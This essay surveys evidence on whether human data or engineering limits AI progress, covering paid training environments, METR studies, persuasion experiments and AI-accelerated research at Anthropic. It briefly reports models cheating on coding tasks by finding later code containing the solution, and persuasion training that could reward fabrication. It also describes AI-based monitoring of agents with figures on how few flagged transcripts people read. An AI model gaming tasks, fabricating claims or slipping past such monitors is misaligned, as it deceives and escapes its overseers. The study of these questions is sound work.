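People can come to understand a proof after it has been found. Human experts have worked through the 7/8 proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), and one mathematician called its implications "staggering". In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) isn't aware of any direct practical use for the October results. He has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find uses for them, and he sees this as a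 reason to keep human understanding central. But he adds that people could leave both the understanding and the applying to AI. If AI can build on its own proofs, the lack of human understanding is a loss for mathematicians but may hardly slow the AI down.

### What is left of the human-data view

A model trained on human work can discover things people don't know. No text contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and nobody could have shown how to write one.

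The results also count against Newport's view that the gaps in AI's abilities come from language models themselves. Models have plenty of relevant data and practice in mathematics, and within about a year AI went from winning medals in school competitions to solving problems no one had been able to solve. Ord attributes AI's weakness at asking questions, which Newport could cite in his defense, to a lack of data and rewards. That explanation is much closer to Reed's than to Newport's.

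Patel's June argument, that models learn each skill from hundreds of paid experts, is weaker but not refuted. A model can't have learned how to solve these particular problems from expert demonstrations, but the demonstrations may still have given it the first successes that reinforcement learning needs. The companies haven't said how many demonstrations they bought.

The test did not refute the imitation ceiling, which always allowed for superhuman results where answers can be checked. It also did not refute Reed's argument about missing practice, because a model can practise proofs in a data centre without contact with the outside world.

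An AI system that opened up new fields that mathematicians then wanted to work in would be stronger evidence against the imitation ceiling. No program can score how deep a question is, so a model that asked deeper questions than any person would have gone beyond human work without a reliable score to guide it.

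## Work that leaves no record and has no automatic check

In most jobs, unlike in proving theorems, nobody has recorded the steps people take, and no program can reliably tell whether the result is good. AI companies try to make up for this by paying people to invent practice tasks and ways of scoring them.

### How companies make practice tasks

For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at the startups that sell them training environments. Many environments are copies of software, such as a spreadsheet or Airbnb's website. The builders write tasks for a model to do in the copy, such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates, and a program checks the answer. Specialised startups make many of these environments, data-labelling companies also sell them, and AI companies increasingly build their own.

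For work with no single right answer, experts write the scoring rules. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) follows a woman who lost her job in content marketing to AI and took work training it. She joined several hundred people who spent hours on each task, which involved making up a question for a chatbot, writing an ideal answer and listing everything that made it ideal.

The prices in the table come from Barber and Denain, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) and, for China, 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026).

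| What an AI company buys | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One practice task | Usually $200 to $2,000 |
| A simple copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| An hour of a lawyer's time | Up to $400 |
| A recording of someone completing a whole piece of work | About 10,000 yuan ($1,500) |

Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. Companies spend much more than that on compute. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on compute for research and development in 2026.

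Training a model on a task can also cost more than buying the task. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model makes 64 attempts at each task, using 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million tokens. Each task then costs $480 in compute per training run, or $2,400 over five runs. Saving $1,000 on a task therefore makes little sense if a flaw in it wastes $2,400 of compute. Mechanize sells expensive environments, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound.

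### Is there a shortage of experts?

Peter McIntyre's company struggles to hire enough specialists in attacking AI models. He told Transformer that the need for human expertise severely limits how fast anyone can build environments, and that "if you try to do it too quickly, you'll just produce slop."

One founder told Barber and Denain that experts aren't so hard to find, and that the main difficulty is managing them and checking their work. Supervisors have to make sure contractors aren't getting an AI to do the task for them. They also have to stop models from cheating. On some coding tasks, for example, a model can look up a later version of the project that already contains the solution. Closing such loopholes takes many rounds of revision.

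If the founder is right, money would help more, because better management, or AI that spots faulty tasks, could raise output within months, whereas a new specialist may need years of training. Either way, tasks become too easy as models improve. Buyers want tasks that a model solves at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, and may discard a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. Replacements must be harder, and presumably fewer people can write them.

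AI companies already buy a large amount of expert work. Mercor, one of the biggest suppliers, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026 and pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its experts, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which summarizes reporting by The Information. At $45 an hour, the starting rate that attracted the woman in 凤凰网's article, the experts' share would pay for about 9 million hours of work. Reed guessed that replacing what models learned about coding from the internet would take tens of billions of hours. Mercor's 9 million hours are less than a thousandth of that, and they are spread over many fields.

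Much of the economy has hardly any scored tasks, at least in public. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compared 29 benchmarks with an official list of American occupations and found that the benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 work tasks, or about 5%. Coverage is best in computing and mathematics, where 29 of 36 occupations have at least one task with five or more test questions. Only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations do. Mercor profits from filling such gaps, and the map leaves out the private environments that AI companies train on. If practice in one field helps more than a little in others, companies would not need to cover every occupation separately.

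### Does practice carry over?

The evidence so far suggests that what models learn from tasks with checkable answers carries over only partly to other work. When OpenAI used reinforcement learning to turn GPT-4o into o1, the gains were greatest in fields with checkable answers, according to SemiAnalysis. A founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't improve other abilities as much. Even Davidson, who thinks data won't stop an intelligence explosion, writes in the Forethought paper that generalisation from reinforcement learning "still seems to be fairly limited".

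Even within programming, skill at passing tests doesn't fully carry over to writing code that maintainers would accept. Reed's claim that maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench's tests comes from a study by METR (2026). Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Of these, 265 had passed the automatic tests.

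The five models in the study passed the tests on about 56% of their attempts, but the maintainers would have accepted only about 21%. The 21% figure understates the quality of the models' work, because maintainers disagree with each other. When METR showed them human solutions that the projects had adopted, they accepted only 68%. Dividing 21% by 0.68 to adjust for this gives about 31%, a little over half of the 56% that passed.

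Some of the rejected solutions didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which automatic tests don't check. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, because each had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer could read the maintainer's comments and try again. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old.

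The missing skill improved with time. Claude Opus 4 passed more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work, mostly because the extra solutions were poorly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly by writing code better. METR found weak evidence that the share of work maintainers would accept was rising more slowly than test scores, but it couldn't distinguish the difference from noise when it counted only the best model at each point in time.

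Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may fail a different solution that works just as well. 虎嗅网 reports that 59% of 138 SWE-bench problems reviewed had serious flaws, and that OpenAI has stopped using the benchmark. People still have to review the tests, even though programming is among the easiest kinds of work to check automatically.

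### Judging research proposals

Choosing a research project is much harder to score, because it may take months or years to find out whether the choice was good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, their preferences agreed with those of other researchers 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only the preferences that researchers felt strongly about. The final test kept 92 pairs of proposals with scores at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimated human agreement on those pairs at 77%.

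The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 55 of the 92 pairs (60%). A model that guessed would do at least that well about 4% of the time, and the best of ten guessing models would do so roughly a third of the time. So the test provides little evidence that any model had useful judgment. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, among the best models on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance.

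But Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how directly each one answered it. Better instructions might fix that. The test also scores models on agreement with people, so a model with better judgment than the researchers would lose points wherever it disagreed with them.

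The low agreement before discussion is also a problem for AI companies. If experts hardly agree on which proposals are good, quick ratings from thousands more experts would teach a model very little. A company would have to pay experts to discuss proposals at length, or wait to see which projects worked.

The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* summarises a test that used the second approach. A Claude model suggested what to do next at points in past research just before a researcher took a detour. Another Claude model, which could see how the research had turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. It preferred Opus 4.7's step half the time and a Mythos model's step 60% of the time.

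These figures probably overstate the models' ability, since the test used moments when the human had gone wrong and had one Claude model judge another. But the method shows how research records could replace some expert ratings. A company that keeps its research logs can see what its staff tried and what happened next, and use the outcome as a rough score.

### Whole pieces of work

Results on the Remote Labor Index are more favorable to the engineering side. AI systems attempt real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and graphic design, and people judge whether the results are at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best system when the index first appeared.

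Progress on these projects was fast even though no program scores them, so automatic checks aren't essential to fast progress. But the index can't show where the progress came from. Skills from coding may have carried over, or AI companies may have paid designers and architects for demonstrations. The newer models also had better software for using tools.

Epoch AI tried a similar test on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models met 65% of the requirements on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that the two models, which lead Epoch AI's capabilities index, still fell short of the standard it expects of employees.

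A model can meet most of the requirements in each project and still finish few projects. If a project has ten independent requirements and a model meets each one 65% of the time, it meets all ten about 1% of the time. At 90% each, it finishes about 35% of projects. Real requirements aren't independent, but the example shows why the share of finished projects can stay low for a long time and then rise quickly. The low scores of 2026 are therefore a poor guide to how many years remain.

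The gaps in models' abilities are already becoming harder to describe. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls the model "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and he no longer attributes its remaining unevenness to simple errors. That may make the right data harder to buy, because someone has to identify a weakness before anyone can write a task to fix it.

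### Superhuman persuasion

Persuasion can't be checked by formal proof either, yet AI already beats experts at it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and people try to change strangers' views on British policies in online chats. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and could win cash prizes.

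The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. In the first two studies, AI's average was higher than the estimate for every individual persuader. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised them by 21.3 pence.

The feedback that helped make this possible came from surveys. Anyone can measure persuasion by asking people what they think before and after a conversation. Researchers had compared different strategies this way in earlier experiments and found that giving people lots of information worked best, so Hackenburg and colleagues told the models to give lots of information. For the donation experiment, they used a strategy that had worked in an earlier study of political action. They put these strategies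 in the models' instructions rather than training the models on the results.

This kind of feedback is noisy but takes fairly little time to collect. About 1,000 conversations, typically 14 minutes long, were enough to measure the debaters' effect to within about 1.5 points. That is roughly 240 hours of conversation, which is manageable for comparing a few strategies but would take too much time to repeat for thousands of small changes to a model.

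AI's advantage in persuasion came mostly from speed. The models wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the models write at about the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted most of the difference in persuasiveness between groups.

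So these models seem to have been about as persuasive per message as the best people, and to have outperformed them by sending much more information. This fits the idea that learning from human material brings a model to roughly human level, but it also shows that speed can then raise its performance well above that level. Speed helps less in jobs where the next step must wait for a machine to finish or a patient to recover.

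As Reed would expect, the survey score was also a flawed training target, because false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. A company that trained a model to maximise the score could teach it to make things up. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Feedback on lasting persuasion therefore takes months, and a survey after one chat is weak evidence that AI could win an election.

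### Recording a job for four months

Davidson proposes creating records for jobs that have none. If 1,000 people in the same job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would record 4,000 months, or about 333 years, of experience. At 1,800 working hours a year, that is 600,000 hours.

Money wouldn't be the main obstacle. At $45 an hour, all those hours would cost $27 million. Doing this for each of the 923 occupations on Mercor's map would cost about $25 billion, not much more than OpenAI's projected spending on research compute in 2026. Employers already pay most of these people's wages, so the extra cost might be far lower, although specialists would charge more.

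Davidson's figure of 600,000 hours per job is less than a ten-thousandth of the hours that Reed thinks it would take to replace the internet's contribution to coding. The figures differ because Reed has something like today's models in mind, while Davidson assumes that AI research has already produced a method that learns as efficiently as people do. Without such a method, 600,000 hours of recordings might not be nearly enough. Transformer describes recordings of experts at work as probably too unstructured for current methods, although McIntyre thinks this could change.

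Even for an excellent learner, 333 years of experience gathered in four months differs from one very long career. A situation that comes up once in ten working years would appear about 33 times, while an emergency that occurs once in a thousand working years would have a 28% chance of appearing at all. No recording would show a whole two-year project, or whether a decision turned out well five years later. Recording more people over the same four months would capture more rare events, but it still wouldn't capture anything that takes longer than four months.

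This is the strongest part of Reed's reply, and it explains why having every employee of a chipmaker narrate their work might not be enough. Davidson accepts that some skills are so specific to one role that AI would have to learn them by shadowing the person in that role, like an apprentice. The AI could then learn only as fast as the events worth learning from occur.

### Getting permission

Many employers would refuse to make the recordings or hand them over, for fear of helping their competitors. Davidson notes that AI companies now win business customers by promising never to train on those customers' data.

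Recording people's screens would also create a security risk, because the recordings would contain customers' details and trade secrets. 虎嗅网 reports that Mercor suffered a leak of 4 terabytes of data and now faces a class-action lawsuit, and that Meta stopped working with it. A similar leak of screen recordings could be much more damaging.

Some firms also try to keep AI out. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a tool that shops for users, and has blocked most AI agents from its site. Other firms cooperate with AI companies. Barber and Denain list partnerships between OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, and between Anthropic and Benchling, which makes software for biologists.

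High prices can persuade people to sell data they would otherwise keep. 虎嗅网 describes the founder of a profitable AI app who asked a friend at DeepSeek for technical advice. The friend suggested that he sell his users' data instead, and the price was high enough to tempt him. Refusals to sell will probably delay data collection most where a few firms hold all the experience, as in making advanced chips, because an AI company can't easily find another seller.

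### Why self-driving cars took so long

Self-driving cars have been slow to develop, even though companies can film as much human driving as they like. In a case study that Transformer summarises, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that a process similar to AlphaZero's self-play took decades instead of hours, because safety and practical concerns limited the speed of each round of learning.

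Suppose human drivers have a certain kind of serious accident once every 100 million miles. A company would need to drive about 300 million miles without one to be fairly sure its self-driving cars were safer, because cars no safer than human drivers would have about a 5% chance of doing the same. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would take six years to cover that distance. After a major change to the software, some of that evidence would no longer count.

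Simulators and near misses provide faster feedback, so a company needn't rely on serious accidents alone. Most of the history also involved much weaker learning methods than those Davidson expects. If a model could learn to drive in 20 hours, as teenagers do, training would take far less time, but testing wouldn't shorten as much. People trust a teenager who passes a short test partly because they know how millions of other teenagers have turned out, and a new kind of AI driver would have no such track record.

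The cars' slow progress is therefore only weak evidence that human data was scarce, but good evidence that real-world feedback can be slow even after AI companies have plenty of recordings. Feedback would also be slow in surgery, running power grids and other work where mistakes are rare and serious.

### The work that depends most on people

How much AI needs from people depends largely on how soon anyone can find out whether a piece of work was good.

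| Work | When the result becomes clear | What AI still needs from people |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | Within minutes or hours | Worthwhile problems |
| Code | Quickly for tests, later for quality | Good tests and maintainers' judgments |
| Persuading strangers in text | Minutes for a first reaction, months for a lasting one | People to try it on |
| Contracts, designs and reports | Hours, if an expert reviews them | Examples, scoring rules and reviews |
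| Choosing research projects | Months or years | Careful expert judgments and records of past projects |
| Running a company or a chip factory | Often years | Access to the workplace and its records |

AI will probably need the least new human data for work whose results it can measure itself. Contracts, designs and reports still depend heavily on experts, but AI scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly, which suggests that this dependence may not last long.

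AI depends most on human data for work where records are missing and results are slow, such as running organisations and operating specialised factories. AI could eventually learn this work from its own experience on the job, but it would have to wait for the results. No amount of compute would reveal now how today's decisions will look in 2031. A company's archives can already show how its decisions from 2021 turned out, so for slow work, old human records may be more valuable than anything an AI company could pay people to produce now.

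## Whether people limit the pace of AI research

AI companies can record how their own researchers work, and many experiments give results within days, so a lack of data limits AI research less than it limits running a chip factory. But even a company with all the data it could use may have to wait for people to choose experiments, review code and decide what to train next. The kind of intelligence explosion Davidson describes would require AI research to proceed without waiting for people.

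### The limit on partial automation

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay the same, so the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so it could never go more than five times faster.

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers first used for computers:

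speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

p is the share of the original time that goes into the work AI can help with, and s is how many times faster that work becomes.

| Share of the work AI can help with | Speed-up if AI makes it ten times faster | Speed-up if it takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Once AI does most of the work quickly, extending it to the remaining tasks helps more than making it faster. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code, and the company called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

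The law assumes people keep doing the same work in the same proportions, which they usually don't. One Anthropic researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. This makes the total speed-up hard to calculate from the speed-up of each task, so it is better to measure how fast the models are improving.

### METR's study of Anthropic

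The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study for eleven weeks. They interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

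Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how task difficulty varies give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress was also fairly slow before late 2025, which could make the later improvement look bigger than it was.

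When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One explanation METR offers is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. The doubling is itself an estimate with wide error bars.

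Readers can't check that judgment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. There are some reasons to trust METR anyway. It took no payment from Anthropic, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that its team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

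Anthropic was more cautious in public, saying in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

### Faster staff and more code

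In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff voted with emoji on how much the best internal model sped up their own work. On average, they said it made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

METR (2026) had earlier criticised a more formal survey, the one in Anthropic's February risk report. It objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research suggested that a third party should survey or interview the employees instead.

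Controlled trials, by contrast, probably understate AI's value. In METR's trials, software developers submit tasks and then have to do some of them without AI. METR (2026) reported that by early 2026, 30% to 50% of developers were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI is likely to help most on the tasks they held back.

Counting code is more objective, but it doesn't measure research directly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as in earlier years. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, agrees that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, but argues that, under standard economic models, it implies coding agents alone have made each researcher more than twice as productive (Kwa 2026). For example, if research output grew only with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times the code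 would double research output.

Kwa assumes that each new line of code is as useful as an old one and that AI doesn't write longer code to do the same job. These are big assumptions, given how often software maintainers reject AI-written code that passes its tests. He says some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

Spending on AI tools has grown quickly too. Patel cites OpenAI figures showing that the top 10% of its researchers by AI use went from using about $1,000 a day of internal coding agents at the start of the summer of 2026 to over $7,000 by the end of August. This shows that OpenAI considers the agents worth a lot of compute, but not how much faster its models are improving as a result.

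### How much of the work Claude leads

Anthropic has also tried to measure AI's part in each research task. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, explains the method:

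1. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from work logs, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026.
2. It sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level.
3. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task.
4. A separate Claude model rated the automation on a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement.

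At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. More than 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI, but Claude did none of it with full autonomy.

Claude graded its own part in the work, which is a weakness, but the same kind of grader would have to become much more lenient in six months to produce a rise from under 1% to 26%. The measure also doesn't show how much time AI saved. If the 26% took no time and nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. A larger speed-up would have to include help with work that people still lead.

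Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to automating all of it by the end of that year. According to METR's *Notes*, however, a simple model by Kwa predicted in February that 99% automation would come around 2032. The share of research that AI leads could rise quickly until only the hardest tasks are left, and by Amdahl's law those tasks would then determine the pace.

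### Google DeepMind's faster releases

Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind credits AI with some of its recent progress. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. The article describes AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, not AI that builds them alone.

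AI could be a major factor in AI research without making progress any faster. If each advance is harder than the last, a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep improving at the same rate. Google's more frequent Gemini releases don't necessarily show faster progress, because a company can release models more often by dividing the same progress into smaller steps.

### Human labour or compute?

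Researchers spend part of their time waiting for experiments to run. If they worked ten times faster with the same number of chips, they might spend most of the time they saved waiting. A shortage of compute could therefore be mistaken for a limit set by people, or make such a limit hard to see.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working to double the company's progress. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in its Anthropic study. Her calculation has three steps:

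1. Progress comes from better algorithms as well as larger training runs, and the growth of training runs hasn't sped up. So algorithmic progress has to more than double, to perhaps 2.5 to 3 times its old rate.
2. Researchers need both labour and compute to find better algorithms. If these are about equally important, labour has to increase by roughly the square of the speed-up. Cotra allows a range of two to three for the speed-up, which makes four to nine times as much labour.
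3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of this, the labour needed is higher still, perhaps ten times the old amount.

The first step can be checked using the earlier estimate that algorithms account for 55% of progress and compute for 45%. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress must be (2 − 0.45) / 0.55, or about 2.8, times faster to double the overall rate of progress.

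Cotra's tenfold speed-up means that each researcher does ten days' work in a day. Hiring ten times as many people would help much less, because large teams spend a lot of time coordinating. She notes that her figure is close to the 12-fold speed-up in the Slack polls. The match gives some support to both figures, but neither is precise enough for it to mean much.

The second step matters most for what limits research. The table compares Cotra's assumption with a stricter one, in which half the time goes into experiments that can't run any faster.

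| How much faster researchers work | Speed of research if labour and compute count equally | Speed of research if experiments take half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Twice | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 times | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 10 | 2.0 |
| No limit | No limit | 2 |

On Cotra's assumption, better labour can make up for scarce compute. Researchers with more time to think can design smaller experiments, spot bugs before an expensive run and cancel runs that are going badly. On the stricter assumption, better labour can't make up for scarce compute, and research at most doubles in speed.

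If algorithmic progress at Anthropic is 2.8 times as fast as before, it has already passed that limit. But the 2.8 figure depends on METR's central estimate. With the lower figure of 1.4 for overall progress, algorithmic progress would be only about 1.7 times as fast, which is consistent with both assumptions.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks the doubling rules out the strongest claims about compute, under which extra labour should have made little difference. It doesn't rule out a compute shortage that begins to matter later, which he always considered more plausible. He now expects AI to automate research sooner than he had thought, but is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating, which he says "still could go either way". Even if it didn't, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster.

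*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. This finding would better support the case for an intelligence explosion if readers could see METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, but Anthropic redacted it.

### Is the loop strong enough?

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the feedback is far too weak for that. The technology writer Ramez Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve itself, but estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He relies mainly on these claims:

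1. AI helps much less with real research than with benchmarks.
2. Keeping up the same pace takes exponentially growing resources, because ideas get harder to find.
3. So the industry may need better AI merely to stop progress from slowing down.
4. The available data doesn't show progress accelerating.

As a simplified illustration of his estimate, suppose each 1% improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further improvement of k%. If k is 1 or more, each improvement leads to another at least as large, and the loop keeps going without outside help. If the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself, k is between 0.1 and 0.2. A 10% improvement then leads to another 1% or 2%, which leads to a still smaller one, for a total of between 11% and 12.5%. AI does contribute to its own progress, but the effect fades out unless companies keep adding chips and people.

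Naam's fourth claim didn't hold up for long. He published it in September 2026, less than six weeks before METR's report. He couldn't have seen the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models, and Mowshowitz says those scores make a lasting acceleration hard to deny. From public models alone, one can still argue that there was one jump and no change in the trend.

Naam's second claim holds up better. Anthropic's progress doubled while its compute and workforce were also growing, so the doubling doesn't show what the loop would do if only the AI improved. But it suggests that the loop is stronger than the September data implied. Naam warned that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that he could be underestimating it too.

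### Ideas and judgment

If AI only wrote code faster, people would still have to supply the ideas. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it might soon.

An agent with a reliable score can try many ideas and keep the best without knowing in advance which are good, although somebody still has to decide what to measure. Trying many ideas could help a lot in AI research, since even the best model did only slightly better than chance at predicting which research proposals experts would prefer.

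Arvind Narayanan expects people to keep work that is essential but hard to specify. In AI research, this might include noticing that a benchmark no longer measures anything useful, or persuading two teams to combine their projects.

As AI speeds up well-specified tasks, hard-to-specify work takes up a larger share of a researcher's time. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours of a 40-hour project on well-specified tasks and 10 hours on hard-to-specify ones. If AI cuts the 30 hours to 3, the project takes 13 hours, and the hard-to-specify share grows from 25% to 77%. The researcher becomes more of a bottleneck but finishes about three times as many projects in the same time. So Narayanan could be right about who does the important work, and AI progress could still speed up a lot.

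He could also be wrong about how long the division will last. Nobody can write down exact rules for recognising a face, but neural networks learned to do it from examples. AI may be able to learn other work that nobody can specify exactly, if there are enough records of people doing it well. In that case the apparent limit on labour is really a shortage of data, which AI companies are unusually well placed to fix. Anthropic found its 15,000 tasks in ordinary records from a single month. Records of bold decisions that turned out well are much rarer, because each company trains only a few large models a year and can't rerun one to see what a different decision would have done.

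### Lambert's friction

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about training language models, expects AI to take over much of the labour without setting off an explosion. In *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026), he wrote that an explosion requires AI to improve itself without people, each improvement to lead to a bigger one, and the process to keep running without losing efficiency. He thinks friction prevents all three conditions from being met, and that progress will be closer to linear than exponential.

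Lambert argues that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can lower a model's prediction error, or raise its score on one test, by trying thousands of small changes. The best human researchers make many ideas work together without damaging the model's other abilities, and no single score measures that. He says that over 90% of the challenge in the later stages of training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance. If the time required were proportional to the difficulty, automating all the rest would make the work only 1.1 times faster.

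By October, Lambert saw a larger role for AI in research. He thought it reasonable to expect AI to automate pretraining research within two to three years, at least for choosing data and designing models of the present kind. Much of this work has clear measures, such as how many tokens each chip processes per second. He also considered many training environments poor but clearly fixable. He still thought the resulting models would be similar in nature to today's, and that good ideas would become more valuable as they became easier to carry out.

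METR's results don't settle this, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, on which Lambert also expects rapid gains. They count somewhat against his straight line, since Anthropic's rate of improvement roughly doubled. His claim about the nature of the models may also matter less than it seems. The first reasoning models were still transformers that predicted one token after another, and reinforcement learning made them far better at mathematics and programming, so AI could improve the present kind of model a great deal before it needed to invent a new kind.

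### Who checks the work

People still do some work that AI could do, because companies want a person to check before AI acts. This is part of the reason people still review code. A company can shorten the wait for review by hiring reviewers or by letting AI do the reviewing.

Anthropic already relies mostly on AI to monitor its AI agents. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, and that an automatic system blocked about 0.002% of them. Other software reviews the agents' past actions and flags about 100,000 transcripts each week, and people read about 50 of those.

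At that rate, human review hardly slows the agents down. Spending ten minutes on every flagged transcript would take more than 400 full-time reviewers. Anthropic could afford them, but if reviewers had to approve each action in advance, the lost time would hurt the company much more than the wages.

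## What each answer means for catastrophic risk

If human data is the limit, dangerous AI will probably develop in public, as companies deploy AI in one industry after another. If engineering is the limit, it could develop inside a single company before anyone else knows about it. So the answer affects where people should look for danger and how much warning they can expect.

### If human data is the limit

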